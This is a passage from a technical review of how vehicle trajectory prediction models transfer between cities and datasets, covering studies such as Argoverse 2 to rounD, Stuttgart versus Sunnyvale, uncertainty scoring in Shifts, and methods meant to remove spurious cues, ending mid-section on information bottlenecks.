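Four recent studies trained trajectory prediction models in one place and tested them in another. Schumann and colleagues trained four models on Argoverse 2 and tested them on rounD, a set of drone recordings of German roundabouts. In *Beyond Features*, Demmler, Häringer and colleagues (2025) recorded traffic in Stuttgart and in Sunnyvale, California. They also tested models trained on their recordings on Argoverse 2, and the reverse. In *DeepUrban*, Selzer and Flohr (2026) used nuScenes and drone recordings from San Francisco and three German locations. In *How vehicles change lanes after encountering crashes*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied drivers in Nanjing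 and Chongqing, China.

The reference in the table is the error of the same type of model trained at the test place, except where marked with an asterisk. For San Francisco, the reference model was trained on all four of Selzer and Flohr's locations, and for the lane changes, the reference is the model's own error at its original site. All errors are in metres.

| Trained on | Tested on | Model | Metric | Reference | Transferred model | Change | After fine-tuning |
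|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argoverse 2 | rounD | ADAPT | minFDE, 6 s | 3.62 | 6.34 | +75% | 3.59 |
| Argoverse 2 | rounD | FJMP | minFDE, 6 s | 5.78 | 15.07 | +161% | 6.99 |
| Argoverse 2 | rounD | AutoBot | minFDE, 6 s | 3.99 | 12.46 | +212% | 3.18 |
| Argoverse 2 | rounD | Wayformer | minFDE, 6 s | 2.98 | 8.07 | +171% | 2.68 |
| Argoverse 2 | Stuttgart and Sunnyvale | QCNet | minFDE, 6 s | 0.69 | 1.37 | +99% | 0.70 |
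| Stuttgart and Sunnyvale | Argoverse 2 | QCNet | minFDE, 6 s | 0.60 | 0.99 | +65% | – |
| Sunnyvale | Stuttgart | QCNet | minFDE, 6 s | 0.71 | 1.78 | +151% | – |
| Stuttgart | Sunnyvale | QCNet | minFDE, 6 s | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0% | – |
| Munich | nuScenes | ScePT | FDE, 4 s | 3.00 | 3.05 | +2% | – |
| Munich | San Francisco | ScePT | FDE, 4 s | 0.60* | 0.80 | +33% | – |
| Nanjing | Second Nanjing site | CS-LSTM | ADE, 5 s | 0.803* | 0.917 | +14.2% | – |
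| Nanjing | Chongqing | CS-LSTM | ADE, 5 s | 0.803* | 0.970 | +20.8% | – |

In new cities and countries, prediction error ranged from unchanged to three times as high. Distance does not explain the range, since the model that lost no accuracy was trained in Germany and tested in California.

### American models at German roundabouts

Schumann and colleagues selected moments from rounD when one driver is already in a roundabout and another, about to enter, can wait or go ahead. Such scenes are rare or absent in Argoverse 2, which probably explains much of the loss in accuracy. In an example from Demmler and colleagues, a QCNet trained on Argoverse 2 has trouble keeping its forecasts on the road at a roundabout.

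Further training on rounD, for a twentieth of the epochs used to train a model from scratch, recovered most of the lost accuracy. AutoBot and Wayformer then had lower errors than versions trained only on rounD, while FJMP's error was still 21% higher. Each figure comes from a single trained model, and AutoBot's results vary widely between runs.

Schumann and colleagues also used the roundabout scenes to test how well the models predicted whether a driver would enter or wait. They measured this with the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model gives a higher probability of entering to a driver who entered than to one who waited. Guessing scores 0.5. The models trained only on Argoverse 2, an American dataset, scored 0.966 to 0.984, and those trained on rounD scored 0.974 to 0.990. The American-trained models were therefore almost as good at distinguishing drivers who entered from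 those who waited, even though their best forecasts ended 6 to 15 m from the true position. Their position errors probably had more to do with the driver's path or speed around the roundabout than with the decision to enter.

Every model's AUC was close to 1, so the decision may have been easy to predict, perhaps because drivers who were going to wait had already slowed down. A harder test might reveal differences in yielding habits.

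### Stuttgart, Sunnyvale and Argoverse 2

Demmler and colleagues, most of them at the engineering company Bosch, built a dataset of about 90,000 scenes in the same format as Argoverse 2. It is roughly a third the size of Argoverse 2, yet models trained on it transferred better to Argoverse 2 than models trained on Argoverse 2 transferred to it.

They attribute this to the variety of their recordings, which include country roads, motorways and many roundabouts, with speeds up to 150 km/h. The fastest vehicles in Argoverse 2 reach about 70 km/h. Faster traffic also makes errors in metres larger. The two datasets' maps differ too, for example in how they divide lanes into segments.

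A second experiment compares the two cities within the Bosch dataset to avoid the differences in recording. The vehicles and the map format are the same, and traffic keeps right in both cities.

| Training data | Stuttgart: minADE / minFDE (m) | Sunnyvale: minADE / minFDE (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Both cities | 0.49 / 0.71 | 0.35 / 0.58 |
| Stuttgart only | 0.50 / 0.71 | 0.39 / 0.71 |
| Sunnyvale only | 0.93 / 1.78 | 0.43 / 0.71 |

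In the last row, the Sunnyvale model's final error was 0.71 m in Sunnyvale and two and a half times as large in Stuttgart. But the Stuttgart model did slightly better than the Sunnyvale model even in Sunnyvale, with an average error of 0.39 m compared with 0.43 m, so the last row alone doesn't establish that the Sunnyvale model had learned something peculiar to California.

A shortcut should help a model where the correlation holds, as the crowding cue did in the two-site example. The Sunnyvale model had no such advantage over the Stuttgart model. Demmler and colleagues conclude that the Sunnyvale recordings were too few and too uniform to train QCNet properly. More of them came from highways, so the model had fewer examples of other roads. Shortcuts may still have contributed to the loss of accuracy, because small datasets contain more accidental patterns, but the size of the loss is not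 evidence that they did.

Adding the Sunnyvale recordings to the Stuttgart ones still lowered the final error in Sunnyvale by 18%, from 0.71 m to 0.58 m. Some of that gain may come from the examples of Californian driving, and some from having more scenes, particularly highway scenes. Adding the same number of new Stuttgart scenes instead would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

### One Munich junction and nuScenes

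Selzer and Flohr trained ScePT, a model that jointly forecasts the movements of small groups of interacting road users, on 505 scenes from a junction in Munich. The junction is next to a pedestrian area, and people often cross the road outside the crossings. The researchers scored one forecast per vehicle on validation scenes.

The final error for vehicles was 0.68 m in Munich and 3.05 m on nuScenes, 4.5 times as large. Nearly all of the increase came from nuScenes being harder for ScePT to forecast rather than from a failure to generalise, since the model's error there was still 3.00 m when it trained on 500 nuScenes scenes. One likely reason is speed, since cars moving slowly through a crowd do not travel far in four seconds.

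Training on both datasets lowered the error on nuScenes by 44%, to 1.67 m. Both earlier models evidently had too little training data, which may have hidden a difference between them, since two poorly trained models can have the same error for different reasons.

Training on more places did not always reduce the error. The Munich model had an error of 0.80 m in San Francisco. Adding training scenes from a Stuttgart junction and a car park in Sindelfingen raised the error to 0.98 m. It fell to 0.60 m only when the training data also included San Francisco. The San Francisco validation set contains only about 21 scenes, so a few unusual vehicles could account for these differences.

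### Lane changes after crashes in two Chinese cities

Chen and colleagues flew drones over a merging section in Nanjing during the morning rush hour for a year and recorded 50 crashes. They extracted 1,374 lane changes that drivers made to get past the crashed vehicles. In 79% of these, at least one driver in the next lane refused to let the vehicle in, compared with 22% to 29% of ordinary lane changes at the same site.

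They trained models on these recordings and tested them on 325 similar lane changes elsewhere in Nanjing and 117 in Chongqing. The average error of CS-LSTM, an older model, rose by 14.2% at the second Nanjing site and 20.8% in Chongqing. Moving the model to another road in the same city therefore raised its error by more than two-thirds as much as moving it to Chongqing.

Chen and colleagues' own model predicts whether the driver behind will yield and uses this to forecast the path. Its error rose by only 6.7% and 9.9%. Predicting the yielding decision may have helped, but the model also differs from CS-LSTM in other ways, and they did not test it at the new sites without the yielding component.

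The manoeuvre, the time of day and the method of recording were similar at all three sites, which rules out several possible causes of the increase. However, nobody trained a model on data from the second or third site to check whether lane changes there were harder to forecast even for a local model.

### Difficulty and transfer as separate factors

Let *E*(*a*→*b*) be the error at place *b* of a model trained at place *a*. The rise in error when the model moves from *a* to *b* is the product of two factors:

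*E*(*a*→*b*) / *E*(*a*→*a*) = [*E*(*b*→*b*) / *E*(*a*→*a*)] × [*E*(*a*→*b*) / *E*(*b*→*b*)]

The factor in the first pair of brackets compares two models that each stay at home, so it measures how much harder place *b* is to forecast. The other factor compares the visiting model with a local one on the same scenes. Calculated from the final errors in the studies above, the factors are:

| Move | Total rise | Difficulty | Transfer |
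|---|---|---|---|
| Argoverse 2 to rounD (Wayformer) | 5.89 | 2.18 | 2.71 |
| Argoverse 2 to Stuttgart and Sunnyvale | 2.28 | 1.15 | 1.99 |
| Stuttgart and Sunnyvale to Argoverse 2 | 1.43 | 0.87 | 1.65 |
| Sunnyvale to Stuttgart | 2.51 | 1.00 | 2.51 |
| Munich to nuScenes | 4.49 | 4.41 | 1.02 |

The move from Munich to nuScenes has the second-largest total rise but almost no transfer loss. If a study reports only how much worse a model did in a new place, readers cannot distinguish this case from the move to rounD.

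The factors are still approximate because the amount of training data affects both. A local model trained on few scenes makes its own city look difficult and a model from another city look good by comparison. In the Sunnyvale row, the whole rise counts as transfer loss, although a shortage of data explains at least part of it.

### A design that would separate the causes

At least five things can raise the error in a new city, and each needs its own control.

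| Cause | Example | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Too little training data | Sunnyvale compared with Stuttgart | Equal numbers of scenes from each city |
| Harder scenes | nuScenes compared with Munich | A model trained in the test city |
| Different recording methods | Lane segments in Argoverse 2 and the Bosch maps | The same vehicles, software and map format |
| Local conventions | How readily drivers let others in | Weighted test scenes, described below |
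| Spurious cues | Crowding near junctions | Weighted test scenes, described below |

Suppose one fleet records cities A and B. Researchers draw the same number of training scenes from each and match them for speed and road type. They do five training runs on A, five on B, and five on an equal mixture of the same total size, then test all 15 models in both cities. If the models trained on A still do worse in B than those trained on B, neither the amount of data nor the difficulty of the scenes can be the reason.

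The remaining loss comes from a mixture of conventions, spurious cues and any road shapes that the matching missed. Fine-tuning on a few local scenes cannot separate these causes, because it can correct all three. A better method is to weight the test scenes so that they restore the suspected correlation. Suppose that 90% of crowded scenes in A are at junctions, but only 30% in B. When averaging the errors in B, the researchers could give crowded junction scenes a weight of 0.9/0.3 = 3 and other crowded scenes a weight of 0.1/0.7 = 0.14, and weight the quiet scenes in the same way. Crowding would then be as good a clue to junctions as it was in A.

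If the gap between the models from A and B disappears with these weights, the models from A were probably relying on crowding. A gap caused by different following distances would remain, because drivers in B keep the same distances whatever weights the researchers use. The method works only for cues that someone has thought to test.

Demmler and colleagues' comparison of Stuttgart and Sunnyvale is the closest to this design, since it uses the same recording method in both cities and has a local model for each. It would be simple to also draw equal numbers of scenes from each city.

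### Predicting transfer from the data

In *Unveiling Transferability in Trajectory Prediction via Latent Scene Embeddings*, Westny, Axelsson and colleagues (2026) tried to predict how well a model would transfer without training it first. They compared 24 datasets, counting the five ETH-UCY sites separately.

Westny and colleagues use a network to compress each road user's past motion, neighbours and surrounding map into 32 numbers. During training, one decoder reconstructs the past motion from these numbers and another forecasts the future motion. Road users who move and interact in similar ways should therefore receive similar numbers. Each dataset is then summarised by the average and spread of these numbers. The spread includes variation both within and between scenes.

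They then calculate the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how badly the distribution of the training data *t* covers that of the test data *e*. With a single number per road user instead of 32, and normal distributions with means *μ* and standard deviations *σ*, it would be

*D*(*e*‖*t*) = ln(*σ_t*/*σ_e*) + [*σ_e*² + (*μ_e* − *μ_t*)²] / (2*σ_t*²) − 1/2

Suppose a varied dataset has a standard deviation of 4, a uniform one has a standard deviation of 1, and their means are equal. Training on the varied dataset and testing on the uniform one gives a divergence of 1.39 + 0.03 − 0.5 = 0.92. The reverse gives −1.39 + 8 − 0.5 = 6.11. For the real datasets, the score is 358 when training on Waymo and testing on nuScenes, and 36,602 for the reverse. This asymmetry is useful because transfer is also asymmetric. Westny and colleagues note that *UniTraj* (2024), an earlier comparison of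 driving datasets, also found that models transferred better from the large datasets to nuScenes than in the other direction.

#### How well the score works

To test the score, Westny and colleagues trained a small version of QCNet on each dataset and tested it on the other 23, which gives 552 pairs. They measured error as minADE over three seconds. The rank correlation between the divergence and the error was 0.811, where 1 would mean that both rank the pairs in the same order. The ratio of the datasets' average speeds alone had a correlation of 0.624 with the error.

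The correlation probably overstates how informative the score is about driving in different cities. In 190 of the 552 pairs, one dataset is an ETH-UCY pedestrian site and the other is not, and a model of motorway traffic can be expected to differ from a model of people walking. Errors in metres also depend on how fast the road users in the test set move. In addition, the authors chose some settings of the score partly by how well the resulting score correlated with transfer error.

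A second test avoids the problem of speed by ranking the training sets separately for each test set. The table compares four rules for choosing one of the 23 available training sets.

| Rule for choosing the training set | Average rank of the choice | Choice among the best three | Average excess error over the best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest divergence | 3.0 | 83% | 21% |
| Closest average speed | 6.3 | 38% | 70% |
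| Largest dataset | 9.1 | 21% | 243% |
| Random | 11.9 | 13% | 667% |

The divergence is clearly the best of these rules. The largest dataset did poorly, which also shows that more data cannot make up for training on the wrong kind of traffic. Size did matter a great deal, however, between Stuttgart and Sunnyvale, where the traffic was more similar.

The score also partly predicts how much accuracy a model loses on its original dataset after fine-tuning on another. The rank correlation is 0.729, but with only 20 pairs, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.403 to 0.913. In Demmler and colleagues' results, the Argoverse 2 model's final error on its original dataset rose from 0.60 m to 0.82 m after further training on the Bosch data.

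#### Country and type of traffic

Three German motorway datasets overlap in the learned space, and Westny and colleagues suggest this may reflect regional driving patterns. But AD4CHE, a Chinese dataset, lies close to two American highway datasets, I-80 and US-101. AD4CHE and the American datasets all contain a lot of congestion, so traffic conditions may matter more than the country.

In *SWIFT*, Wang, Rao and colleagues (2026) build a similar idea into a prediction model. The model estimates whether traffic is flowing freely or congested and adjusts the links between road users to match. They report better generalisation to unseen locations.

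The divergence combines differences in speed, road type, sensor noise, local conventions and spurious cues into a single score, so a large value does not show which of these causes are responsible.

### Recognising unreliable forecasts

A vehicle that forecasts poorly in a new city could still drive safely if it could detect which forecasts were unreliable. Malinin and colleagues created the *Shifts* dataset to test this ability. Its driving data, from Yandex's self-driving cars, contains 600,000 scenes (1,667 hours) from six cities. Yandex divided the scenes by city and weather so researchers can test a model in both familiar and new conditions.

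Malinin and colleagues argue against scoring uncertainty by how well it distinguishes familiar data from shifted data, as many earlier studies did, because a model may forecast accurately in an unfamiliar place or badly in a rare situation in a familiar one. The Stuttgart model, for example, forecast accurately in Sunnyvale. A detector that raised an alarm in every Sunnyvale scene would correctly identify the change of city, but the vehicle would slow down without good reason.

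#### Retention curves

They instead measure whether high uncertainty goes with large errors. To build an error-retention curve, they calculate the average error of all forecasts. They then replace the forecasts with the true answers, starting with the most uncertain forecasts, and record the average error after each replacement.

Suppose a model makes four forecasts with errors of 8, 2, 1 and 1 m. The table shows the average error when its uncertainty ranks them correctly and when the ranking is reversed.

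| Share of forecasts kept | 100% | 75% | 50% | 25% | 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct ranking | 3.00 m | 1.00 m | 0.50 m | 0.25 m | 0 m |
| Reversed ranking | 3.00 m | 2.75 m | 2.50 m | 2.00 m | 0 m |

The area under the curve, called R-AUC, is 0.81 for the correct ranking and 2.19 for the reversed one, and lower is better. A model can improve its score by making smaller errors or by ranking them better. Halving every error while keeping the reversed ranking would give 1.09, which is still worse than the 0.81 from ranking the original errors correctly.

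A companion measure, F1-AUC, sets a limit on acceptable error. With a limit of 2.5 m, three of the four forecasts are acceptable. If the model keeps the three forecasts it is most certain about, the correct ranking keeps all three acceptable ones and has an F1 score of 1. The reversed ranking keeps the forecast with the 8 m error and drops an acceptable one. Two of the three forecasts it keeps are acceptable, and it keeps two of the three acceptable forecasts, so its F1 score is 0.67. F1-AUC is the area under the curve of F1 score plotted against the share of forecasts kept.

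In *Shifts*, the true answers represent help from a person, such as an operator who takes control of the vehicle. An operator could not take over for half of all forecasts, so the part of the curve where the model keeps nearly all its forecasts is the most relevant to driving. Malinin and colleagues therefore also report the F1 score with 95% of forecasts kept.

#### Ensembles and shared shortcuts

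The baseline method in *Shifts* is an ensemble, a group of models trained separately on the same data. Averaging their predictions usually reduces error, and disagreement among them indicates uncertainty. Malinin and colleagues reason that each model learns different spurious correlations, so averaging partly cancels them out.

Their results on another *Shifts* task, predicting air temperature, fit this reasoning. In familiar climates and seasons, an ensemble of ten models reduced the typical error from 1.60 °C to 1.52 °C, or 5%. In unfamiliar ones, it reduced the error from 2.60 °C to 2.37 °C, or 9%. The ensemble's error was still 56% higher in unfamiliar conditions than in familiar ones.

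Ensembles are suited to accidental patterns that differ between training runs, like the neighbours on which Jost and colleagues' five models disagreed. They offer much less protection against a correlation that is strong throughout the training data. In the two-site example, ten models trained on the pooled scenes would all learn the crowding rule. In the new city, their predictions would agree and be wrong 90% of the time, so comparing them would give no warning.

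Disagreement can also be a weak signal in practice. In Itkina and Kochenderfer's test between Singapore and Boston, using it to detect the unfamiliar city worked little better than chance.

#### Probabilities and early warnings

A model's probabilities might also help identify unreliable predictions. In the roundabout experiment, Schumann and colleagues measured the expected calibration error, the average gap between a predicted probability and how often the event occurs. If drivers enter in 70% of the cases where a model gives a 90% chance, the gap is 0.2. The four models trained on Argoverse 2 had errors of 0.42 to 0.50, and even those trained on rounD had errors of 0.26 to 0.50.

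The probabilities were therefore unreliable both at home and abroad, although the models ranked the drivers well by AUC. Wayformer's calibration error was exactly 0.500 with all three kinds of training, which suggests that part of the problem was how the experiment converted a few forecast paths into a probability of entering.

Developers could also look for a warning before a vehicle starts operating in a new city by using Westny and colleagues' divergence to compare a sample of local traffic with the training data. This requires recordings from the new city but no model trained there. When Westny and colleagues left three datasets out of the training of their compression network, it still placed them near similar ones, with Waymo close to Argoverse and the motorway set exiD close to highD. The comparison would give one score for the whole city, so the vehicle would need another signal to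 identify the individual scenes where its forecasts are likely to fail.

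## Training methods meant to remove shortcuts

Researchers have tried to train models to rely less on spurious features. The methods differ mainly in how they identify those features. Some compare data from different sites, some let the network divide up its own features, some limit the information the network can use from neighbouring road users, and some use a simulator to identify which features are spurious.

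### Penalising rules that differ between sites

Liu and colleagues keep the recordings from each site separate during training. Ideally, the decoder *g*, which turns the features from the encoder φ into a forecast, would be the best possible one at every site at once. Checking this directly would mean finding the best decoder for each site every time the encoder changed, which is difficult in practice. They therefore minimise

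(1/*K*) Σ_e [*R_e*(φ, *g*) + λ ‖∇_g *R_e*(φ, *g*)‖²]

where *K* is the number of sites, *R_e* is the average error at site *e*, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The gradient ∇_g *R_e* is a list of slopes, one for each weight in the decoder. Each slope shows how the error at site *e* would change if that weight increased slightly. Where *g* is already the best decoder, all the slopes are zero. If the best use of a feature differs between sites, no single decoder can make the slopes zero everywhere, so the penalty stays above zero.

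In the two-site example, the junction cue was right 75% of the time at both sites, and the crowding cue was right 90% of the time at site A and 80% at site B. Let +1 stand for stopping and −1 for driving on. Suppose the encoder passes on only one cue, and the decoder multiplies it by a weight *w*. If the error is half the squared difference between forecast and outcome, the slope of the average error with respect to *w* at a site is *w* − (2*p* − 1), where *p* is the cue's accuracy there.

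| Cue passed on | Best pooled *w* | Slope at A, B | Error at A, B | Mean error | Gradient penalty | Variance of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junction | 0.5 | 0, 0 | 0.375, 0.375 | 0.375 | 0 | 0 |
| Crowding | 0.7 | −0.1, +0.1 | 0.185, 0.325 | 0.255 | 0.01 | 0.0049 |

Ordinary training produces a model that relies on crowding because that gives a lower mean error. With the penalty, the total for crowding is 0.255 + 0.01λ, which is higher than the total for the junction cue when λ is above 12.

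The last column shows a related method from *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (Krueger and colleagues, 2021), which penalises the variance of the site errors instead of the slopes. Here, training would select the junction cue once λ is above about 24. The variance penalty is simpler to compute, but it also applies when one site is just harder to predict than another. For example, a locally trained model's final error was over four times as large on nuScenes as in Munich. If one rule were best at both places, the gradient penalty would be zero, but the variance penalty would still be large, and training could reduce it by making the Munich forecasts worse.

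In Liu and colleagues' own tests on pedestrians, the gradient penalty helped a lot with injected noise, helped modestly at one real site, and did not help when only local style changed.

CILF, a causal method, applies the same division of features to driving. *Curb Your Attention* (Ahmadi, Mercurius and colleagues, 2024) reproduces its results on the INTERACTION dataset, with different driving scenarios and locations in training and testing. Adding CILF lowered the average error of three older models by 3% to 5%, for example from 2.19 m to 2.09 m. MTR, a newer model without any such method, had an error of 0.42 m on the same kind of test. The scoring may differ, since MTR makes several forecasts for each vehicle, but using a better ordinary model seems to have helped far more than adding CILF.

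### When the penalty fails

Two sites are enough to expose one unstable cue but may not reveal a pair of them. Suppose the number of parked cars is a second cue, right 80% of the time at site A and 90% at site B, the reverse of crowding. If the cues err independently, a forecast based on their sum has the same best weight (0.47) and the same error (0.169) at both sites, so both penalties are zero. Its error is also lower than the junction cue's 0.375, so training would choose it however large λ was. In a new city where both cues are right only 10% of the time, its error would be 1.62.

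*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) shows that, in a simple linear setting, invariant risk minimization can fail unless there are more training sites than spurious features. nuScenes has data from two cities and Argoverse 2 from six, and nobody knows how many spurious features a street scene contains.

Kamath and colleagues found a different failure, which can occur with a single unstable cue. The practical version of Arjovsky and colleagues' penalty checks only one slope, which shows whether multiplying every forecast by a constant would reduce the error. In Kamath and colleagues' second case, the stable cue was right 90% of the time, while the unstable cue was right 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other. The table compares two rules for that case. It gives forecasts in the direction of the stable cue, with 1 meaning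 certainty.

| Rule | Forecast when cues agree | Forecast when cues disagree | Penalty | Mean training error | Error when the unstable cue is right 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable cue only | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Both cues | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.35 |

The second rule uses the unstable cue, but its penalty is zero at both sites, so training selects it. After the reversal, it does worse than the ordinary pooled model, whose error is 0.28. The variance penalty would do better here because the second rule's errors differ slightly between the sites (0.151 and 0.167). Liu and colleagues' formula is a stricter check than a single slope because it covers every weight in the decoder.

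The penalty's weight, λ, is also hard to choose. Liu and colleagues searched values from 0.001 to 100. In the noise experiment, the penalty lowered accuracy within the training range, so a developer who chose λ by accuracy at familiar sites would set it to zero. Choosing it well requires data from a validation site where the correlation is different, which a developer usually lacks.

### Subtracting the surroundings

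The counterfactual method of Chen and colleagues subtracts a forecast based only on the surroundings from the ordinary one. If the ordinary forecast at a crossroads ends 3 m to the left and the one based only on the surroundings ends 2 m to the left, the corrected forecast ends 1 m to the left. The method makes the same subtraction whether the 2 m reflects where a few recorded people happened to be going, which makes the correction an improvement, or a footpath that bends to the left, which makes it a mistake.

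Liu and colleagues also object that the method merges the sites before estimating the bias, which discards the evidence about which correlations vary between sites. The results on real recordings are weak. When Rahimi and colleagues applied this kind of intervention to AutoBot, its average error rose from about 0.52 m to 0.53 m on ETH-UCY and from about 0.56 m to 0.58 m on recordings of basketball players.

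### Separating features with a generative model

GCRL, a method by Shirahmad Gale Bagi and colleagues, represents each past path with two random vectors. The first, *z*, is meant to capture invariant features and follows a single distribution. The second, *s*, is meant to capture local style and follows a mixture of distributions, so that different places can form separate clusters. A decoder uses samples of both to reconstruct the past path and forecast the future one. Training rewards accurate forecasts and reconstructions, and keeps the two vectors close to their assigned distributions.

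The forecast for place *e* then averages over both vectors:

P(*y* | do(*x*), *e*) = average of P(*y* | *x*, *s*, *z*), with *s* drawn from P(*s* | *e*) and *z* from P(*z*)

This is the backdoor adjustment from the crowding example, with estimated vectors in place of the known type of place.

GCRL's error stayed constant at 0.97 m in the noise experiment. Shirahmad Gale Bagi and colleagues attribute this to the reconstruction step, which they say removes the noise, but a model that ignored the added input would also have a constant error, probably a similar one. Rahimi and colleagues list five learned models with errors of 0.93 to 1.09 m on the same site's original recordings, which have no added input.

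Within the training range, the ordinary model's error was 0.80 m, lower than that of any of those five models, probably because the added input reveals part of the future path. If so, the robust methods were less accurate in that experiment mostly because they made less use of information that no real sensor would provide.

In the simulation with different gaps between pedestrians, GCRL's average error was 8.8% lower than that of Liu and colleagues' method. However, Shirahmad Gale Bagi and colleagues scored only the best of 100 forecasts, which by itself lowers the error. The elaborate distributions for *z* and *s* may be unnecessary, since replacing them with simpler ones reduced the error from 0.087 m to 0.077 m at a gap of 0.6 m.

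### CaDeT

Pourkeshavarz, Zhang and Rasouli, in *CaDeT* (2024), apply the idea of separation to vehicles, without using site labels. Their network computes a relevance score for each element of the scene and converts the scores into two sets of weights:

causal weights = softmax(scores)

spurious weights = softmax(−scores)

The softmax function turns any list of numbers into positive weights that sum to one. If an oncoming car, a cyclist and a parked car have scores of 2, 0 and −1, their causal weights are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, and their spurious weights are 0.04, 0.26 and 0.71. The network uses these weights to build one causal and one spurious summary of the scene.

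During training, the program repeatedly replaces the spurious summary with altered versions. To keep these realistic, it draws them from the range of variation found among the scenes in the current training batch. It then adds a penalty for any variation in the forecasting error:

*L* = *L*_task + λ Var_I(*L* with spurious summary *I*)

This resembles the variance penalty above, with artificial alterations taking the place of sites. In use, the model forecasts from the causal summary alone.

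CaDeT's weakness is that the network alone determines which features go into which summary. If it puts the crowding cue into the causal summary, the alterations do not change that cue, so the penalty does not discourage the network from using it. Liu and colleagues' method uses evidence from several sites that crowding is unstable, whereas CaDeT uses only its own relevance scores, and crowding would seem highly relevant in the pooled data.

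Pourkeshavarz and colleagues tested robustness by altering road users' past tracks to worsen predictions, by deleting non-causal agents, and by training on some cities and testing on others. The altered tracks raised CaDeT's average error on Argoverse 2 by 20%, from 0.701 m to 0.841 m. They raised the error of Forecast-MAE, a model that first trains by filling in hidden parts of scenes, by 23%. With half the training data, the increases were 21% for CaDeT and 55% for Forecast-MAE.

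The summary scores for this test are unreliable. The reported average size of CaDeT's change in error is 0.087 m, but its average error rose by 0.140 m. The average size of the changes cannot be smaller than the average change, so at least one of the figures must be wrong.

For the city test, they trained on Miami, Pittsburgh and Austin and tested on the other three Argoverse 2 cities.

| Model | Usual split, all cities: minADE / minFDE (m) | Unseen cities: minADE / minFDE (m) |
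|---|---|---|
| Forecast-MAE | 0.837 / 1.489 | 0.897 / 1.613 |
| CaDeT | 0.713 / 1.186 | 0.638 / 1.182 |

CaDeT's final error in the unseen cities was 27% lower than Forecast-MAE's. But CaDeT's average error was lower in the unseen cities than on the usual split, where its training had included every city. Leaving a city out of training cannot make forecasts there more accurate, so either those scenes were easier for CaDeT or the runs differed by chance. Comparing CaDeT with a version trained in the test cities would have shown which explanation was right.

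The baseline, Forecast-MAE, may also have been poorly trained in the city test, which would account for some of CaDeT's advantage. Its average error was 0.837 m on the usual split in that test, but 0.712 m on the original validation scenes in the first test. Like any test within Argoverse 2, the city test provides little evidence about driving outside the United States.

### Learning which neighbours to use

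Ahmadi and colleagues' model, CRiTIC, decides which agents may influence each other before it makes a forecast. It first encodes each agent separately, together with the nearby map. A second network, the causal discovery network, then gives each pair of agents a score *c_ij* between 0 and 1 for how likely agent *j* is to influence agent *i*. The scores act as gates on the attention weights *α_ij*, so the update for agent *i* during training is

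Σ_j *α_ij* [*c_ij* *v_j* + σ(1 − *c_ij*) *ε_j*]

where *v_j* is the information from agent *j*, *ε_j* is random noise and σ is the strength of the noise. If a parked car has a score of 0.1, only a tenth of its usual information gets through, and noise replaces the rest. In use, the noise is switched off, and a threshold turns the scores into links that are either present or absent.

The scores would be useless if every gate were open, so a further penalty pushes the average score towards a small preset value, which limits the network to opening a few gates. In a second training task, the network reconstructs the hidden features of some agents from the agents linked to them.

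Ahmadi and colleagues use "causal" to mean Granger-causal. One series Granger-causes a second if its past improves the forecast of the second beyond what the second's own past provides. By that definition, a crowd gathering at a bus stop causes the bus to arrive, because the crowd helps predict the arrival. A neighbour that merely indicates the type of street could pass the same test.

Ahmadi and colleagues checked the links against the human-made Waymo labels using the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for perfect agreement. CRiTIC scored 0.37. Random guessing would score about 0.13, the share of agents that people labelled causal, so the links are informative but often wrong.

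#### Results after deleting agents

The table gives the results of the deletion test for models trained to forecast only the Waymo vehicle.

| Model | minADE before deletion (m) | Abs(Δ) as a share of minADE before |
|---|---|---|
| MTR | 0.339 | 21.5% |
| CRiTIC, 20% of links kept | 0.362 | 16.0% |
| CRiTIC, 4% of links kept | 0.389 | 9.9% |
| CaDeT | 0.253 | 10% |

CRiTIC uses MTR to make its forecasts, so the first three rows are closely comparable. Keeping only 4% of the links cut sensitivity by more than half but raised the error on unaltered scenes by 15%. Ahmadi and colleagues point out that a model with no links would be perfectly robust but useless in traffic. They recommend choosing the number of links through a safety analysis.

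They also found that CRiTIC was less sensitive than the other models they compared, even with all the links open, so the gates had evidently changed what the rest of the network learned. CaDeT had both low sensitivity and low error, so it probably did not become robust by ignoring useful neighbours.

Small differences in this test mean little, because results for the same model vary between papers. For MTR trained on a fifth of the Waymo data, Ahmadi and colleagues measured a sensitivity of 19.5%, while Jost and colleagues measured 12.7%. In the same setting, CRiTIC with 20% of its links had a sensitivity of 15.4%, which is better than the first MTR result but worse than the second. The two groups' training and scoring may differ in ways that affect the results more than the method being tested does.

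#### Results in new places

Ahmadi and colleagues also tested CRiTIC on unfamiliar scenarios and locations in INTERACTION, and reported that performance across domains improved by up to 29%.

| Model | Average error, training → new places (m) | Gap | Final error, training → new places (m) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTR | 0.14 → 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.34 → 1.07 | 0.73 |
| CRiTIC | 0.19 → 0.39 | 0.20 | 0.51 → 1.07 | 0.56 |

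The gap between average errors in the training places and the new ones fell by 29%, from 0.28 m to 0.20 m. Of that 8 cm, 5 cm came from worse forecasts in the training places and only 3 cm from better forecasts in the new ones. The final error in the new places did not change. A vehicle in an unfamiliar city would benefit only from the 3 cm improvement in average error.

### Compressing the information about neighbours

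Jost and colleagues tried a less drastic limit, the conditional information bottleneck. It compresses the description of the neighbours before the model combines it with the target's own motion. If *X*₁ is the information about the neighbours, *X*₂ the target's past, *Y* its future path and *T* the compressed description, training minimises

−*I*(*Y*; *T* | *X*₂) + β *I*(*X*₁; *T* | *X*₂)

Here *I* is mutual information, which measures in bits how much one quantity reveals about another. The first term rewards the description for revealing the future path, and the second penalises it for any information it retains about the neighbours. With β = 0.01, for instance, keeping ten bits about a parked van is worthwhile only if they add more than 0.1 bits about the target's path to what its past already reveals.

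A bottleneck removes irrelevant information, but not necessarily shortcuts. In the two-site example, crowding correctly predicts whether a car will stop 85% of the time, which gives 0.39 bits of information. The junction is right 75% of the time and gives 0.19 bits. Each cue takes one bit to store, so if the bottleneck has room for only one, it keeps crowding and drops the junction.

Jost and colleagues added the bottleneck to five models, trained several copies of each and compared the average errors.

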